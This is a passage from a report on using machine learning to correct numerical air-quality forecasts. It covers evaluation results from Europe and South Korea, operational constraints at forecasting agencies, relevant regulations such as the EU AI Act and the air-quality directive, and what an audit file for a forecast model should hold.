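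Both methods clearly beat the uncorrected forecast. With the global method, a random forest had the lowest RMSE for all four pollutants, 22 to 48 per cent lower than the numerical forecast's. With the local method, ridge and lasso regression were best for daily averages and daily peaks. The local method was better for nitrogen dioxide, which depends more on nearby traffic. An agency's choice between a readable regression equation and a random forest could depend on how often its numerical model changes.

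Bertrand and colleagues also scored warnings for ozone above 180 µg/m³, which occurred on 1.3 per cent of station days that summer. A boosted-tree model trained on all stations did best, with a critical success index of 0.34 against 0.22 for persistence. Persistence always issues as many warnings as there are exceedances, so for 100 exceedances and h correct warnings, its index is h / (200 − h). An index of 0.22 therefore corresponds to about 36 correct warnings. If the boosted model also issued 100 warnings, about 51 would be correct. The uncorrected numerical forecast issued few warnings, but most of them were correct.

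Petetin et al. (2022), who corrected CAMS ozone forecasts, concluded that an agency must first choose the score that suits its purpose, because they found that simpler methods can do better on peaks. According to Bertrand and colleagues, a boosted-tree model in that work had the lowest average error (RMSE) but detected exceedances less well than persistence, so it was not the best model for warnings.

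CAMS upgraded its forecast in June 2019, in the middle of the test, and the scores did not drop sharply. That is reassuring, but it was only one upgrade, and the researchers warn that the local method may not work as well after the next one. ECMWF now offers daily station forecasts with a machine-learning correction for ozone, nitrogen dioxide, PM10 and PM2.5. It supplies the uncorrected forecasts in the same format, so a city can check both versions against its own monitors.

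### Forecasters and neural networks in South Korea

South Korea's National Institute of Environmental Research forecasts PM2.5 in four grades, from low to very high, for 19 districts. Its forecasters choose the grade after looking at a numerical model, AI models and the weather. Korean researchers compared the institute's next-day grades for 2019 with those from a numerical model and from LSTMs that corrected its output. Depending on the district, the numerical model was right on 39 to 70 per cent of days, the LSTMs on 72 to 79 per cent and the forecasters on 73 to 80 per cent. The forecasters caught more of the high and very high days than the LSTMs but also raised more false alarms. The forecasters had seen AI forecasts, so the comparison doesn't measure how well they would do without them.

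The researchers nevertheless recommended the LSTMs only as an extra reference for forecasters, partly because the networks depend on the numerical model's output and partly because nobody could explain their wrong forecasts. This is the most direct evidence that a model's opacity can limit its role, although it is a recommendation from researchers and not an official ruling.

Staff at the institute's forecasting centre have continued the work. *A Study on LSTM-Based PM2.5 Forecasting with Increased Training Data Volume*, by Kim, Eun and colleagues, reports that LSTMs for Seoul cut the average bias from 32 per cent to 1.3 per cent and the average error from 43 to 23 per cent. The correlation with observations rose only from 0.79 to 0.85, so much of the gain probably came from removing a steady overestimate, which a Kalman filter can also do. Testing the LSTMs against a Kalman filter would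 show how much they add beyond that correction.

### Computers, staff and monitors

A change of computers can delay a better model by years. NOAA's next regional model would replace 2016 national emissions data with 2022 data, but such a change has delayed it until at least October 2027. The same change has delayed a new global particle model. In the summer of 2024, aerosol optical depth averaged 0.152 at ground stations. The new global model gave 0.143, while the current one gave 0.101, about a third too low. It can also be hard to tell whether a finished model is in use. Yang lists a new smoke and dust model among current operations but elsewhere describes it as still in real-time testing, with its launch due in the third quarter of 2026.

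Forecast models also depend on each other. Canada's air-quality model takes its weather from another of the ministry's models, and when the ministry retired that model in 2024, the air-quality team had to switch to a different one. The air-quality model also has to run within a 30-minute slot, so its developers used only two particle sizes. The 2024 upgrade reduced computing further by merging two runs, one with wildfire emissions and one without. The difference between the two runs had shown how much of the forecast PM2.5 came from fires. The merged system instead identifies smoke by its chemical make-up, so its smoke figures include particles from other sources and no longer isolate the contribution from fires.

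Staffing and hardware needs are further barriers to using machine learning. Environment and Climate Change Canada says in its *Artificial intelligence integration roadmap for numerical weather and environmental predictions* that it needs graphics processors, new AI specialists and training for current staff. It plans to start with open-source AI models, run them as an additional source for forecasters, and later retrain them on its own data. It will keep numerical models at the core of its forecasting until an AI system matches their accuracy and dependability. The ministry also warns that learned models can give physically inconsistent results.

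Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) announced in May that it had begun operating a hybrid system that combines its numerical weather model with an AI model, after positive results in all stages of testing. Weather forecasts drive the air-quality model, so if the hybrid system supplies them, the air-quality team will depend on a neural network it did not choose and should repeat its own tests after the change.

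Finally, a machine-learning model needs past data from the monitors it uses. Almost 1,500 US sites measure fine particles, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the EPA and the Forest Service lend smoke-monitoring kits on request. A borrowed kit measures current smoke, but Idaho's system accepts only sites with at least three years of data. The three-day European method could include a new monitor within days, which makes it attractive for towns that have just obtained one.

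### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties, including record-keeping and human oversight, for "high-risk" systems. These are safety components of certain regulated products and systems for listed uses such as policing, recruitment and the safe management of road traffic. Air-quality forecasting isn't listed, so an ordinary pollution forecast appears not to be high-risk. A system that closed roads automatically when it forecast high PM2.5 would be harder to classify. The Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision also covers only listed systems. An agency must still disclose when an AI system has written a bulletin that informs the public, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

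Member states have until 11 December 2026 to bring the EU's 2024 air-quality directive (2024/2881) into national law. It requires authorities to inform the public when pollution exceeds an alert or information threshold, and also when they predict that it will. They must state the area affected, the expected change in pollution and the reasons for that change. These reasons are physical, such as weak wind or smoke from a fire, so a forecaster has to identify them from weather maps rather than from a SHAP chart. The directive also gives modelling a larger role in assessing air quality and sets requirements for how well models agree with measurements.

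FAIRMODE, a European forum on air-quality modelling, has a test for forecasts that uses persistence as the baseline:

indicator = forecast's RMSE / persistence's RMSE

A forecast passes if FAIRMODE's indicator is no more than 1. Without its allowance for measurement uncertainty, the indicator equals 1 minus the skill score used in the Elche study. XGBoost, with an average skill of −0.19 for next-day PM10, would score 1.19 and fail, while SARIMA, with 0.03, would score 0.97 and narrowly pass.

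The UK has a standard for publishing records of the algorithmic tools government uses. Central departments must complete a record for a tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The record covers what the tool does, why the department uses it, its data, its risks and the role people play in using it. A model used to issue public pollution alerts could reasonably qualify. A department can complete the record even if nobody can interpret the model.

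A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office set minimum practices for federal agencies' "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. AI is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. NOAA could argue that its forecast guidance isn't high-impact because state forecasters make the final decision. The memorandum doesn't bind the states, so it doesn't cover Idaho's and Washington's systems.

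None of these rules requires an agency to choose an interpretable model for air-quality forecasts. The agency must still show that it tested the model, that people remain responsible for it and that it gave the public reasons.

### Four readers and one audit file

The same forecast needs different accounts for different people.

| Reader | Question | Useful account |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster on duty | Should I change this number before I publish it? | How the model has done in similar weather, and whether any of today's inputs are missing or odd |
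| Auditor | Can someone else reproduce the forecast and check its record? | Saved data and code, with scores against persistence and the previous system |
| Court | Did the agency follow its rules, given what it knew that day? | The rule, the forecast as issued, the model's known error rates and the name of the official who decided |
| Resident | How bad will the air be, why, and what should I do? | The area, the cause in plain words, the uncertainty and health advice |

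An auditor reviewing Delhi's restrictions of November 2026 would record a false alarm. A court hearing a builder who had lost two days' work would probably care more about what the Commission knew on 6 November, including how often earlier forecasts of "severe" air had come true. The Commission could give that figure only if it had kept count beforehand.

An audit file for each model should therefore hold more than the daily inputs, outputs and readings:

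- the period and stations used for training, and any days the developers removed, such as the four smoke days at Kennewick
- the results of every trial stage, including failed ones, with the rivals and scores that the agency chose in advance
- the approval, with the names of those who gave it and any objections from forecasters
- each retrained version, with the date on which it came into use
- the alert trigger, and the expected hit rate and false alarm ratio at that trigger
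- changes to the monitors, the weather model or the emissions data
- the reasons given to the public, and the evidence for them
- every switch to the fallback system, and any restrictions in force when the readings were taken

Frequent retraining makes the file larger but still manageable. The European method produces a new model every day, but each one can be rebuilt from about 3,000 rows of data, the software version and the starting number for its random choices. If the agency doesn't save that number, an auditor who repeats the training will get a slightly different forest, and perhaps a different answer on a day when the forecast was close to the threshold.
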